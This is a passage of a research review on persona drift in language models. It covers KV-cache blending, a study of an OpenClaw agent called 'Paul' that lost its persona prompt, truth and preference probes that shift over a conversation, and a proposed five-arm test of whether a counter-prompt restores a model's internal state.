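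Nadaf also had a model process identical replies after two different system prompts, but did so to find persona directions. Sun and colleagues used identical text to rule out an explanation. Identical text can serve the same purpose in a test of a counter-prompt if the comparison is with a conversation that never contained the persona, instead of with a second character.

### Partly mixed caches

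After a counter-prompt, the cache is neither all pirate nor all Assistant. Sun and colleagues came closest to this situation when they blended the two caches in the middle layers instead of replacing one with the other:

new entry = α × Priya's entry + (1 − α) × the nurse's entry

| Share of Priya (α) | Alignment | Priya's markers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
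| 1.00 | 0.89 | 15.5 |

The density of markers lags well behind Priya's share of the cache. With half of each entry replaced, the markers reach only about a fifth of their full density, and with a quarter replaced, there are almost none. Ten replies of 50 tokens contain fewer than about 400 words in total, so a density of 0.6 is about two matches, compared with one in the conditions where no transfer took place.

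A counter-prompt doesn't blend entries in this way, but the comparison is reasonable because attention takes a weighted average of the values. If a head gives a quarter of its weight to pirate tokens and the rest to plain ones, the average is about the same as if every value were one-quarter pirate. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the keys, because blending them also changes where the attention goes.

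These figures suggest that a counter-prompt could remove nearly every "arr" while a quarter of what the middle layers take from the cache still came from the pirate persona. A list of 19 phrases would miss a slight change in tone, so the replies might still not be entirely normal. Someone who judged the counter-prompt by its most obvious effects would probably stop checking too early.

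## The agent "Paul": normal conversation under a different identity

In February 2026, the user of an always-on personal agent accidentally came across a shift of this kind. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had an assigned persona called Paul. When the user greeted it on Discord, a chat service, it referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that it had no direct access to Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent resumed talking as Paul, apparently back to normal.

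Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reconstructed the incident and tested its causes on the same version of the model. The shift was the reverse of the one in the pirate example. The agent started in its assigned persona and moved toward the model's default, so a return to baseline here means speaking as Paul again. The user's correction worked somewhat like a counter-prompt, though it only contradicted the agent and never told it to be Paul.

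### How the persona dropped out of the prompt

Paul ran on a customised version of OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to messaging apps. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals with an automatic message, called a heartbeat, that prompts it to check for anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent is supposed to reply HEARTBEAT_OK.

Repetition had not gradually displaced the persona, although Fraile Navarro at first suspected that it had, because the agent had answered a series of heartbeats before the greeting. In 46 tests with Paul's description in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, the agent never failed.

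The cause was in the software. OpenClaw called the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own long system prompt. OpenClaw appended Paul's description to that prompt when it started a conversation, but not when it resumed one. OpenClaw's *CLI Backends*, documentation from February 2026, lists this as the default, with the system prompt sent only on the "first" turn.

Fraile Navarro confirmed this by logging what reached the model. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 messages of the conversation history remained. The missing 17,176 characters included the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the chat channel information.

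This makes some of the agent's odd behaviour look more reasonable. Its prompt no longer mentioned Discord, so it had some grounds for denying that it could use it. But the history still contained everything Paul had said and done, and the agent treated it as a record of someone else.

### One automatic exchange was enough

The main experiment varied whether the software supplied the persona on every turn or only on the first, and whether 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats came before the user's greeting. The agent was counted as failing if it included the heartbeat code in a reply to a person, did not recognise the chat channel, or treated Paul as someone else ("identity dissociation"). A model from a different developer judged the last two kinds of failure without being told the condition, and its judgments agreed well with a human coder's.

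Follow-up experiments then changed the history or restored the prompt.

| History before the greeting | Persona in the system prompt at the greeting | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Yes, as on every turn | 0 of 20 |
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | No | 37 of 40 |
| Conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona | No | 0 of 20 (dissociation only) |
| Heartbeats | Yes, restored for this turn | 0 of 10 |

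The difference between 0 of 20 and 37 of 40 is far too large to be due to chance, although 0 of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent. A single heartbeat produced some failure in all ten sessions and dissociation in eight. Dissociation occurred in seven sessions with 3 heartbeats, six with 7, and ten with 15.

Fraile Navarro concludes that the effect doesn't build up with repetition. That may be right, but the rate started at eight out of ten, so it had little room to rise. If each heartbeat added a little evidence against Paul, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to examples in the context, the first one might already have been enough to produce the effect.

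The number of heartbeats did change the form of the failure. After one heartbeat, five of the ten replies to the user's greeting contained only the code. After 15 heartbeats, no replies did, and the agent instead explained at more length that the message was meant for Paul.

The 0 of 20 result after a human conversation shows that losing the prompt doesn't automatically end the persona. This fits how the key-value cache carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, since a conversation full of Paul's own words contains more about Paul than a heartbeat does. However, the two histories differed in both who was writing and what they wrote about. Fraile Navarro acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the heartbeat had its effect because it was automatic or because it contained so little about Paul. The claim in the paper's discussion that conversational evidence alone was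 insufficient to sustain the identity also goes further than this result allows.

Restoring the prompt rescued all ten sessions, even though the heartbeats and the agent's replies to them were still in the history. It also rescued ten of ten when Fraile Navarro left out a line naming Discord as the channel, so the rescue did not depend on that line. In five more sessions, the software supplied the persona, withheld it on the next turn and then supplied it again. In all five, the agent went from treating Paul as someone else to speaking as Paul.

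So a strong enough instruction can undo the shift without changing the history. Shnaidman had much less success with requests and system messages that left the history in place, but judged their effect by probabilities, which is a stricter test. The Paul experiments record only what the agent wrote, and a small difference in probabilities could easily go unnoticed in ten replies.

### Represented and enacted identity

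Fraile Navarro explains the results by distinguishing between represented and enacted identities. An identity is represented if information about it is available to the model, for example in the conversation history. It is enacted if the model speaks as that character, using "I" to refer to it. In the dissociated sessions, Paul was still represented, because the agent could talk about him, but the agent used "I" to refer to Claude.

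In these terms, the model still represents the pirate after a counter-prompt, and that alone could explain any remaining shift in its activations. The important question is whether the model still enacts the pirate.

In the original incident, the user's correction seemed to restore Paul completely. When Fraile Navarro sent the same correction to the 37 agents that had failed, only 13 went back to normal conversation. The agents most often treated the correction as part of someone else's conversation. One replied that this was "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

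To test whether the recovered agents had recovered as Paul, Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" The question doesn't suggest an answer or mention either name. One of the 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 control agents, which had the persona in their system prompt on every turn.

A further experiment shows that an agent can identify itself as Claude without any visible failure beforehand. The original greeting addressed the agent as Paul. Without the name in the greeting, ten agents that had lost the persona prompt all chatted with the user and showed no dissociation. When asked directly who they were, all ten identified themselves as Claude. The shift therefore occurred without the name, which had only made it visible in the earlier sessions.

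In the sessions without the name, the agents called themselves Claude even though the context contained no earlier denials of being Paul. This also answers a possible objection to the 1 of 18 result. The recovered agents had all denied being Paul earlier in the conversation, and those denials stayed in the context, where they might have pushed later answers toward Claude.

### Whether "Paul, Opus 4.5 under the hood" counts as Paul

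The figure of 1 of 18 comes from a way of classifying answers that Fraile Navarro adopted after seeing the data. Under the plan fixed in advance, the judge counted how many agents identified as Paul, which was 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 controls.

The controls were hard to code because they tended to mention both names. A typical answer was roughly that it was Paul, running on Opus 4.5. One coder might count that as identifying as Paul, and another might put it in a separate category for answers that claim both identities. When three models applied the original scheme, they counted from 6 to 17 of the 17 controls as Paul.

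Fraile Navarro then tried a stricter rule, which counted an answer only if the agent claimed to be Paul without naming the underlying model. No agent in either group met it, so the rule couldn't distinguish the groups. The final scheme classifies answers by which identity the agent claims as its own and which it describes as a part or a label.

| Answer to the identity question | Recovered agents | Controls |
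|---|---|---|
| Claims to be Paul, with no mention of the model | 0 | 0 |
| Claims to be Paul, and describes the model as what Paul runs on | 1 | 17 |
| Claims to be Claude, and describes Paul as a role or a name | 4 | 0 |
| Claims to be Claude, and doesn't accept Paul as itself | 13 | 0 |

All three models agreed on every answer under this scheme. The choice of scheme makes little difference to the conclusion, though choosing one after the first has failed is usually a reason for suspicion, because researchers can keep trying schemes until one gives the result they want. The count for recovered agents is 0 or 1 out of 18 either way, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the controls. Even the least favourable coder found 6 of 17 controls speaking as Paul. If that coder found none among the recovered agents, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Fraile Navarro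 discloses all three schemes and reports the final one as a secondary analysis.

A smaller problem is that the paper's text presents the 18 and the 17 as a replication, but according to a figure caption they combine the first run with the replication. The contrast is strong enough to hold despite this too, but it rests on one body of evidence, not two.

### What the identity question measures

Asking an agent who it is takes almost no effort and requires no access to its activations. In these experiments, the question revealed a shift that ordinary conversation had concealed. Someone who read only the friendly reply would have concluded that Paul was back. The case is therefore direct evidence that normal-looking text can hide a change of persona.

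However, an agent could keep Paul's manner, plans and loyalties and still answer "Claude" because its prompt no longer includes an instruction to put Paul first. "Claude" is also a true answer for this agent, and the controls volunteered the model's name too. Berczi and colleagues found that a model can take on Voldemort's identity without his values, and the reverse, keeping a persona's values without its identity, may also be possible. Fraile Navarro didn't compare how the recovered agents and the controls advised the user or handled tasks, so the experiments show that self-identification changed but not how much else changed with it.

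We can't tell from the transcript when the shift took place. An agent that chats normally and then calls itself Claude when asked may have been speaking as Claude all along. Or the chat may have been neutral between the two identities, since a friendly greeting can come from either, and the question may have forced the model to settle on one. Only the first would be a hidden shift, because in the second the model had no definite identity to hide before the question.

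This matters for the 20 sessions that followed a human conversation. Fraile Navarro treats them as cases where the conversation preserved the persona, but the count covers only visible dissociation, and the ten agents that later called themselves Claude had shown none either. Asking the agents in those 20 sessions who they were would have been a valuable check, because rich conversation might preserve Paul's manner without preserving his identity.

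It is also unclear what the agents reverted to. Fraile Navarro interprets it as the model's trained default and connects it with the attraction toward the Assistant that Lu and colleagues found. But on resumed turns the agents still had 27,478 characters of system prompt written for Claude Code. Training and the prompt both favor a Claude identity, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Repeating the experiments with a system prompt that mentions no identity on resumed turns would help separate them. According to OpenClaw's current *CLI backends* documentation, OpenClaw now replaces Claude Code's default prompt with its own for agent turns, apart from a short identity line, so the default prompt should interfere much less with the Paul identity.

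Software can also hide a shift. The OpenClaw version in use at the time removed the heartbeat code from the beginning and end of a reply, and dropped the reply if nothing was left. Fraile Navarro worked out that the software would have dropped nine of the 37 failed replies, leaving the user with no answer. Another 19 would have arrived without the code at the end, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong. Only nine would have reached the user as the agent wrote them. Researchers who study a deployed agent should therefore read the model's raw output and log the system prompt for every turn, because neither is visible in the chat.

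The specific fault is now less likely to recur. Other users reported it about three months after the incident, and OpenClaw's developers changed the default so that the persona is supplied on every turn. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, newer versions of Claude Code also reuse the system prompt recorded on a conversation's first request by default. The experiments also cover only one model and one software setup, with heartbeats in quick succession instead of over hours or days.

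### Comparing four internal states

Fraile Navarro did not measure activations but proposes doing so in future work, using an interpretability method such as the Jacobian lens, from a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues. Researchers would compare the model's internal state in four situations: when the persona prompt is present, when the agent chats normally but calls itself Claude if asked, when it openly treats Paul as someone else, and when it has resumed normal conversation after a correction. They would check whether Paul is still represented when Claude is speaking, and how that representation changes when the prompt returns.

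Activations recorded during the friendly reply, before anyone asked about identity, could show when the shift occurred. If they already resembled those of the openly dissociated agents in the features that indicate who is speaking, the shift occurred before the question, even though the text seemed normal. If they resembled those of an agent speaking as Paul and changed only after the question, the question caused the shift.

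The measurement would have to distinguish speaking as Paul from mentioning him, though. An agent that writes "this message is for Paul" represents Paul in some sense, so a direction that responds to any mention of him would give a high reading. One remedy would be to compute the direction by subtracting activations on replies that discuss Paul as a third party from activations on replies written as Paul, using the same questions for both.

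The prompts also complicate the comparison, because an agent with the persona prompt reads more than 17,000 characters that the others don't, so its activations will differ whoever is speaking. A cleaner comparison would use only agents without that prompt, such as those that had just talked with a person and those that had just answered a heartbeat. Both groups have the same system prompt, but only one showed dissociation, and it showed a great deal. Researchers could give both the same greeting and measure the activations on an identical reply.

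Claude Opus 4.5's weights aren't public, so either Anthropic would have to take these readings or someone would first have to reproduce the effect in an open model. Qwen 3 32B would be a natural choice, since Lu and colleagues have already computed its Assistant Axis and asking the identity question takes only one extra turn.

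## Conversations that change what a direction means

A direction that separates speaking as Paul from mentioning him would have to work as well late in a conversation as at the start. Other tests of whether a model returns to baseline depend on the same assumption. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis from replies to single questions, then projected activations onto it up to 15 turns into a chat. If the conversation changes how the model uses that direction, a projection of 10 at the end may not mean what it meant at the beginning.

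### Factuality on opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for two other properties, factuality and ethics. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" After each question they inserted each possible answer, as if the model had given it, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression, a standard way of separating two groups, to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers. They fitted the regression on 90 percent of the questions and kept the rest for testing.

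Their main measure is

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

where the score says how far an answer lies toward the factual end. A negative margin means that the wrong answers now lie further toward that end than the correct ones.

In the first test, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples of reversed answers followed. By the end of these three turns, the margin on new science questions was negative. An ethics direction also flipped, and Qwen3 14B showed similar but noisier changes.

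Gemma's own answers also reversed, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction had tracked the answer the model should give, which is the true answer until someone asks for the opposite.

### Consciousness and chakras

To get a more robust direction, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data. They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not. One was a previously published conversation about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

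The accuracy of Gemma's answers shows how much each conversation changed its behaviour.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The internal readings followed much the same pattern. Margins stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject, even with the more robust direction. A conversation Gemma produced itself had a similar effect.

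Playing a role seems to affect the readings more than the subject of the conversation does. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings flipped back and forth depending on whether the current speaker claimed to be conscious. Science-fiction stories changed them much less, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change.

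Such a flip may mean that the direction has come to represent something else, or that it still represents roughly "true" while the model, in its role, treats different claims as true. The results on the generic questions favour the second explanation, since a complete change of meaning should have affected them too. Either way, nobody could use the direction to tell whether a claim about chakras was correct.

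A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma more likely to say no. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both contexts, so a successful check on one set of questions late in a conversation doesn't guarantee that the direction will work on another.

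### A late correction

One of their smaller experiments comes close to testing a counter-prompt. They added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the model criticises what it had said.

This single exchange brought the readings on chakra questions considerably closer to the correct answers, but the margin did not become positive again. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

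The shrinkage suggests that the direction separated true from false less well after the critique. That probably doesn't explain the incomplete recovery, because weaker separation alone would make a positive margin smaller without removing it. Something about the chakra claims apparently stayed shifted. However, Lampinen and colleagues report Gemma's accuracy after the critique only for the generic questions, so we don't know whether its answers about chakras had returned to normal. The user also asked the model to review the conversation, not to drop a role.

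### Preferences that follow the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, changed the persona directly. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task. They fitted a direction that predicts this score from the activations at the end of the task prompt. They used no persona prompt during fitting. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

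Next they took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and inserted a reply fulfilling each one. With the default Assistant, Gemma's readings were 4.52 lower on average for the harmful replies than for the harmless ones. Under a prompt for a sadist called Damien Kross, the readings for the harmful replies were 1.15 higher.

Gilg and colleagues also fitted a direction in a separate text-encoding model that read the same conversations. The gap along that direction narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse, so the wording may explain part of the change in Gemma but probably not the reversal. The gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma on the inserted replies. It shrank without reversing on the user's turn in Gemma and on both turns in Qwen.

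The direction therefore seems to represent something like "good by the current persona's standards". Steering along it made Damien Kross more evil but did not measurably change how evil the Assistant was. A high reading alone doesn't show which persona is active, because the Assistant may produce a high reading for a harmless task and Damien Kross may produce one for a harmful task.

A direction like this can still help test reversion if researchers keep the items fixed. If the gap between harmful and harmless replies returned to about −4.5 after a counter-prompt, that would suggest the Assistant's preferences were back. A gap of −1 would be harder to interpret, because a persona that claims inner experience but isn't malicious also narrowed the gap.

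### What a model playing Darwin treats as true

Role-play seems to change a model's representation of truth much less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, they collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.

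They fitted a truth direction on 800 true and 800 false statements with no persona present. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, claims Darwin believed should rise along this direction relative to claims he would have rejected.

A system prompt alone made Llama identify as the assigned character every time. But in Qwen, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, claims the character believes rose by only 0.033 relative to claims the character rejects. They rose at all for only nine of the 15 roles. In Llama, the believed claims rose relative to the rejected ones for all 15 roles, but they still scored as false.

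Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad bad behaviour, had a larger effect. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, its readings rose by 0.28 on the same scale for false claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. Fine-tuning Llama to play the historical characters raised its readings for claims they believed by only 0.05. The two figures are for different kinds of claim, but the models also behaved differently. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the models fine-tuned on the historical roles.

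Sturgeon and colleagues used the original truth direction for the prompted roles because a prompt doesn't change the weights. That isn't a sufficient reason, because Lampinen and colleagues' readings flipped even though the weights hadn't changed.

The two studies may disagree because the model in the chakra conversation had apparently spent several turns making the kind of claims that the questions were about, whereas a prompt describing Darwin's era and manner need not mention the aether. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings on an answer in the model's turn, while the other study mainly took them on statements in the user's turn. But moving those statements to the model's turn made little difference. Running both sets of questions on one model would help explain the discrepancy.

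### A false return and a false residual shift

Lampinen and colleagues studied directions for factuality and ethics, and the other two studies covered preference and truth, so applying their results to persona vectors or the Assistant Axis is an inference. It is a reasonable one because researchers fit persona directions in a similar way, by contrasting examples in short contexts. The Assistant Axis is also already known to change with the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that it changes most for languages with little available text, where its average cosine similarity with the English axis is only 0.577 in Qwen3-32B.

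A simple formula shows what could go wrong:

reading = c − s·p

Here p is how strongly the persona is active, from 0 to 1, c is the reading without any persona, and s is how far a full persona lowers it. Suppose that normal readings run from 9 to 11, and that c = 10 and s = 8 at the start. A full pirate persona then gives a reading of 2. The conversation might change c or s, as in these invented cases:

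| Situation after the counter-prompt | c | s | p | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| False return | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| False residual shift | 7 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

In the false return, most of the persona is still active, but the direction barely registers it now. Lampinen and colleagues' steering result is more extreme because the direction's effect changed sign. In the false residual shift, the persona is gone, but something else about the conversation has lowered every reading.

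When Llama's system prompt gave it a historical role, its readings at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement: by 2.38 for simple facts, 1.99 for absurd falsehoods, 1.88 for false claims the person would have rejected, and 0.91 for false claims the person believed. Readings for the believed claims therefore rose by 0.97 relative to those for the similar claims the person would have rejected. The 0.91 fall alone would wrongly suggest that playing Darwin made the model treat Darwin's errors as even less true.

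These figures are weak evidence about belief, because at layers 24 to 30 the truth direction did no better than chance once statements were in Llama's chat format. They do show how far the whole scale of scores can shift. At layer 56, where the direction ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time, the believed claims' scores still rose by 0.86 relative to those of the rejected claims.

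### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can test the direction on known examples at the point where they want to use it. In separate copies of the conversation, they would insert a pirate reply and a plain reply to the same question after the counter-prompt, and then compute

p = (plain reading − reading) / (plain reading − pirate reading)

For the false return, the known readings are 10 and 9, so p = (10 − 9.4) / (10 − 9) = 0.6, which shows that some of the persona remains. For the false residual shift, the known readings are 7 and −1, so p = 0.

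But this works better for truth than for personas. Labels on factual questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stay correct whatever the conversation has been about. A plain reply written after a pirate conversation can't be assumed to be free of the persona, because the test is meant to find out whether any of it remains. If 40 percent of the persona remained behind every plain reply, with c and s unchanged, the known plain example and the reply being tested would both read 6.8. The formula would give p = 0 despite the residual shift. The inserted examples can therefore show whether the direction still responds to the persona, but the zero point has to come from a conversation without the persona.

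Refitting the direction after the counter-prompt has the same limitation. Both groups of replies would follow the same history, and anything they share, including any remainder of the old persona, would cancel out in the subtraction.

Refitting also takes a lot of data, and the new direction will differ from the old one partly by chance. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the preference direction with one source of tasks left out at a time, and no persona involved, its cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A similarity of 0.75 after a counter-prompt would therefore not be clear evidence that the conversation had changed anything.

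Even a very low cosine similarity between two directions can be misleading. Directions that Gilg and colleagues fitted separately for seven personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet each predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity between the personas' preferences would suggest. Comparing what two directions predict is more informative than measuring the angle between them. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) recommends projecting activations onto a subspace fitted to the task instead of relying on raw cosine similarity.

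Fitting the direction on varied contexts from the start may be better. Gilg and colleagues raised the average correlation between predicted and actual preferences for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71 by training on four personas instead of one, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000. This helps only if the training contexts include the kind of change that the conversation will cause. For example, adding opposite-day examples did not prevent the flips in the chakra conversation.

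Unrelated control questions take less work. If readings on tax law and astronomy have fallen as much as readings on pirate-related questions, the whole scale has probably shifted. The conversation history needs a control too. In Llama, putting biographical facts about a historical figure in the context raised readings on claims that person believed by 0.88 relative to claims the person would have rejected. Neutral encyclopedia facts of the same length raised them by 0.33, so more than a third of the apparent effect did not depend on a persona.

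However, a direction can give normal readings on unrelated questions and fail on related ones. Gemma's readings on general science stayed normal throughout the chakra conversation, while its readings on chakras reversed.

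## How to test whether a counter-prompt restored the internal state

To test whether a counter-prompt restored the internal state, researchers have to induce a persona, tell the model to drop it, and record both activations and behaviour before and after. Control questions about tax law can show whether a reading still works late in a conversation, but not the effect of a counter-prompt. Several studies have done parts of this test, but no published study appears to have done all of it.

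| Study | What induced the persona or shift | What opposed it | Activations and behaviour both read? | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | An instruction to play an information broker | Ordinary questions | Both | An instruction to drop the role |
| Berczi and colleagues | Facts about a person in the context | Contrary facts, or a request to step out of character | Behaviour only | Activations |
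| Shnaidman | Repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer | Retractions, reset requests, removal of the history | Behaviour only, including answer probabilities | Activations, and personas |
| Beckmann and Butlin | A long conversation about AI consciousness | An edit to the key-value cache | Both, in separate experiments | A counter-prompt |
| Sun and colleagues | A system prompt | Another persona's cache | Both | A counter-prompt |
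| Fraile Navarro | Loss of the prompt that described Paul | A user's correction, or the restored prompt | Behaviour only | Activations |
| Lampinen and colleagues | A conversation in which the model claims spiritual powers | A request to report problems in its replies | Both, but behaviour only on generic questions after the request | Persona directions, and a request to drop the role |
| *ContextEcho* | Long coding sessions | A short reminder | Behaviour only, for the reminder | The reminder's effect on activations |

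In a pilot with 200 conversations, *Drift No More* (2026) compares AI agents' activations on every turn with reference activations for their assigned roles, while evaluators judge on every turn whether each agent has departed from its role. The agents are supposed to keep their roles, so the pilot doesn't show what happens when someone tells a model to give one up.

### A placebo for the counter-prompt

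A persona that fades after a counter-prompt may have faded for another reason. In the long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, personas faded even though nobody had asked the models to drop them.

Researchers can also mistake the ordinary weakening of an instruction during a conversation for a leftover persona. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave models one personality and then, in the same conversation, the opposite one. Models told to be low in openness scored 1.0 on a five-point questionnaire scale when that was their only instruction, but 2.3 when they had first been told to be high in it. The paper suggests that the earlier personality left a residue. But a longer conversation might weaken any personality instruction. Researchers could test this by replacing the first personality instruction with a neutral turn of the same length.

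A test of a counter-prompt needs a placebo, a message of similar length and form that doesn't ask the model to drop the persona. *ContextEcho* has a good design for this. Its counter-prompt is a reminder of about 78 tokens that tells the model it is an AI without aesthetic preferences, then shows it an example of a bare one-line answer. The placebo has the same four-message structure but asks for unit conversions.

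The study gave Claude Sonnet 5 four strict formatting tasks that the reminder didn't cover, such as writing data with the keys in alphabetical order. After long coding sessions, the model passed 82.1 percent of these tasks with no inserted message, 89.4 percent with the placebo, and 90.2 percent with the reminder. The reminder's statement about being an AI therefore made no detectable difference to formatting. Without the placebo, readers would probably have attributed the 8.1-point gain to that statement.

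The content did matter for the model's manner. A judge model scored answers to questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the default Assistant's manner. The average was 1.54 with no inserted message, 2.00 with the placebo and 2.91 with the reminder. The placebo thus produced about a third of the reminder's gain:

(2.00 − 1.54) / (2.91 − 1.54) = 0.34

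Two other placebos, one about note headings and one about numbered lists, produced 26 and 45 percent of it. Since placebos differ this much, a test should use several.

However, the reminder partly supplies the answers in this comparison, because it states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and some of the questions are about those preferences. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the same problem in work on keeping a persona stable. A correction tied to specific behaviours reduced the later decline by 87 percent compared with a control, but the same questionnaire items shaped both the correction and the outcome measure. For the pirate persona, a counter-prompt such as "stop saying arr" could remove the word and little else. Some of the behavioural questions should therefore be about things the counter-prompt doesn't mention.

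### Five kinds of conversation

A basic test needs five arms, or groups of conversations, that differ in one planned respect. Every conversation ends with the same question about boiling an egg.

| Arm | Earlier turns | Message before the egg question |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Plain replies to the same user questions | "Please use metric units from now on" |
| Persona | Pirate replies | None |
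| Persona plus placebo | Pirate replies | "Please use metric units from now on" |
| Persona plus counter-prompt | Pirate replies | "Stop being a pirate now" |
| Quoted persona | The model proofreads a pirate's speech but replies plainly | "Stop working on the pirate text now" |

The conversations without a persona supply the baseline, so they should be real conversations of the same length and on the same topics as those with one. *ContextEcho* instead used meaningless filler text as its baseline, matched to each coding session in length and structure. Replacing the session with a shuffled version or an unrelated one shifted the model's manner about as much, so the measured shift came from real coding content in general, not from what happened in a particular session. If the pirate test used filler as its baseline, the effect of an ordinary chat about ships might be mistaken for a leftover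 persona.

The quoted-persona arm accounts for the fact that a model told to stop being a pirate still has to process the word "pirate". In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a concept, such as knives in a description of a kitchen. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the activations to estimate how likely a concept is to be present, and excluded every reply that mentioned the forbidden concept.

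At the last token, the probes' estimate was up to 0.28 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than for prompts unrelated to the concept. This difference peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged over all tokens, the difference reached 0.63 and stayed high through most of the network. If that average includes the instruction, the larger figure partly reflects the words that name the concept. Instructions that described the concept without naming it also raised the estimate, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

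A counter-prompt could leave the reading on a pirate direction below baseline. If the reading is just as low after the model has only proofread a pirate's speech, the remaining shift probably comes from the pirate text in the context. If the reading is lower after playing the pirate than after proofreading, adopting the persona seems to have contributed to the shift.

For a fair comparison, the model should copy out the quoted speech in its own turn before correcting it, because Beckmann and Butlin's readings on user tokens hardly depended on the persona. Copying a pirate's words might draw the model into the role a little, so researchers should check that it still replies plainly and identifies itself as usual. They could also send "stop being a pirate now" in a conversation that never included a pirate, to see what the message does on its own.

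### What to record

The model may word its egg replies differently in each arm, so researchers need the same-text control that Sun and colleagues used for the key-value cache. In this test, they would insert the same plain reply in every arm. The reply should come from a separate conversation without a persona, so that no arm has influenced its wording.

An inserted plain answer about eggs is further evidence that the model is speaking as the Assistant, so by the end of the reply it may have caused some of the recovery that researchers attribute to the counter-prompt. Researchers should therefore report readings from the token just before the reply and from its first few tokens separately, and also take readings on replies the model writes itself.

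The test needs several directions because a change along one may not show up along another. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the Assistant Axis and a direction for a compliant persona is only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which puts the two directions more than 80 degrees apart. For the pirate, researchers might use the Assistant Axis, a pirate vector and a vector for hyperbole.

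They should also measure how far the activations are from baseline outside all these directions. Let d be the mean activation after the counter-prompt minus the mean at baseline, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions. Then

off-axis distance = ‖d − QQᵀd‖

In the earlier example with the states (10, 0) and (10, 6), this distance is 6. Real data are harder to interpret because the distance is never exactly zero. Suppose activations have 5,000 coordinates, each varying independently between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The means of two arms with 60 runs each would be about √(5,000 × 2/60) = 13 units apart by chance, even if the persona had left no trace.

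Researchers can estimate how large a distance chance would produce in real data by shuffling the labels that say which arm each run belongs to and recomputing the distance many times. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a similar check on persona vectors. They randomly flipped the labels on the replies used to compute each vector, recomputed the vector, and steered with it. The shuffled vectors had almost no effect, while the real ones had effects 3 to 10 times as large. A distance larger than chance would produce might still reflect only the different history, so the comparison with the quoted-persona arm is important here too.

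*Tracing the Persona Circuit* gives a reason to take readings at several layers. It describes how a model combines cues about a requested character into an intention, then turns that intention into words. When a model drifts out of a role, its representation of the character is often still present but too weak to override the default Assistant. Similarly, a model might write plain text after a counter-prompt while a weakened pirate representation remains in its middle layers.

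### Later turns

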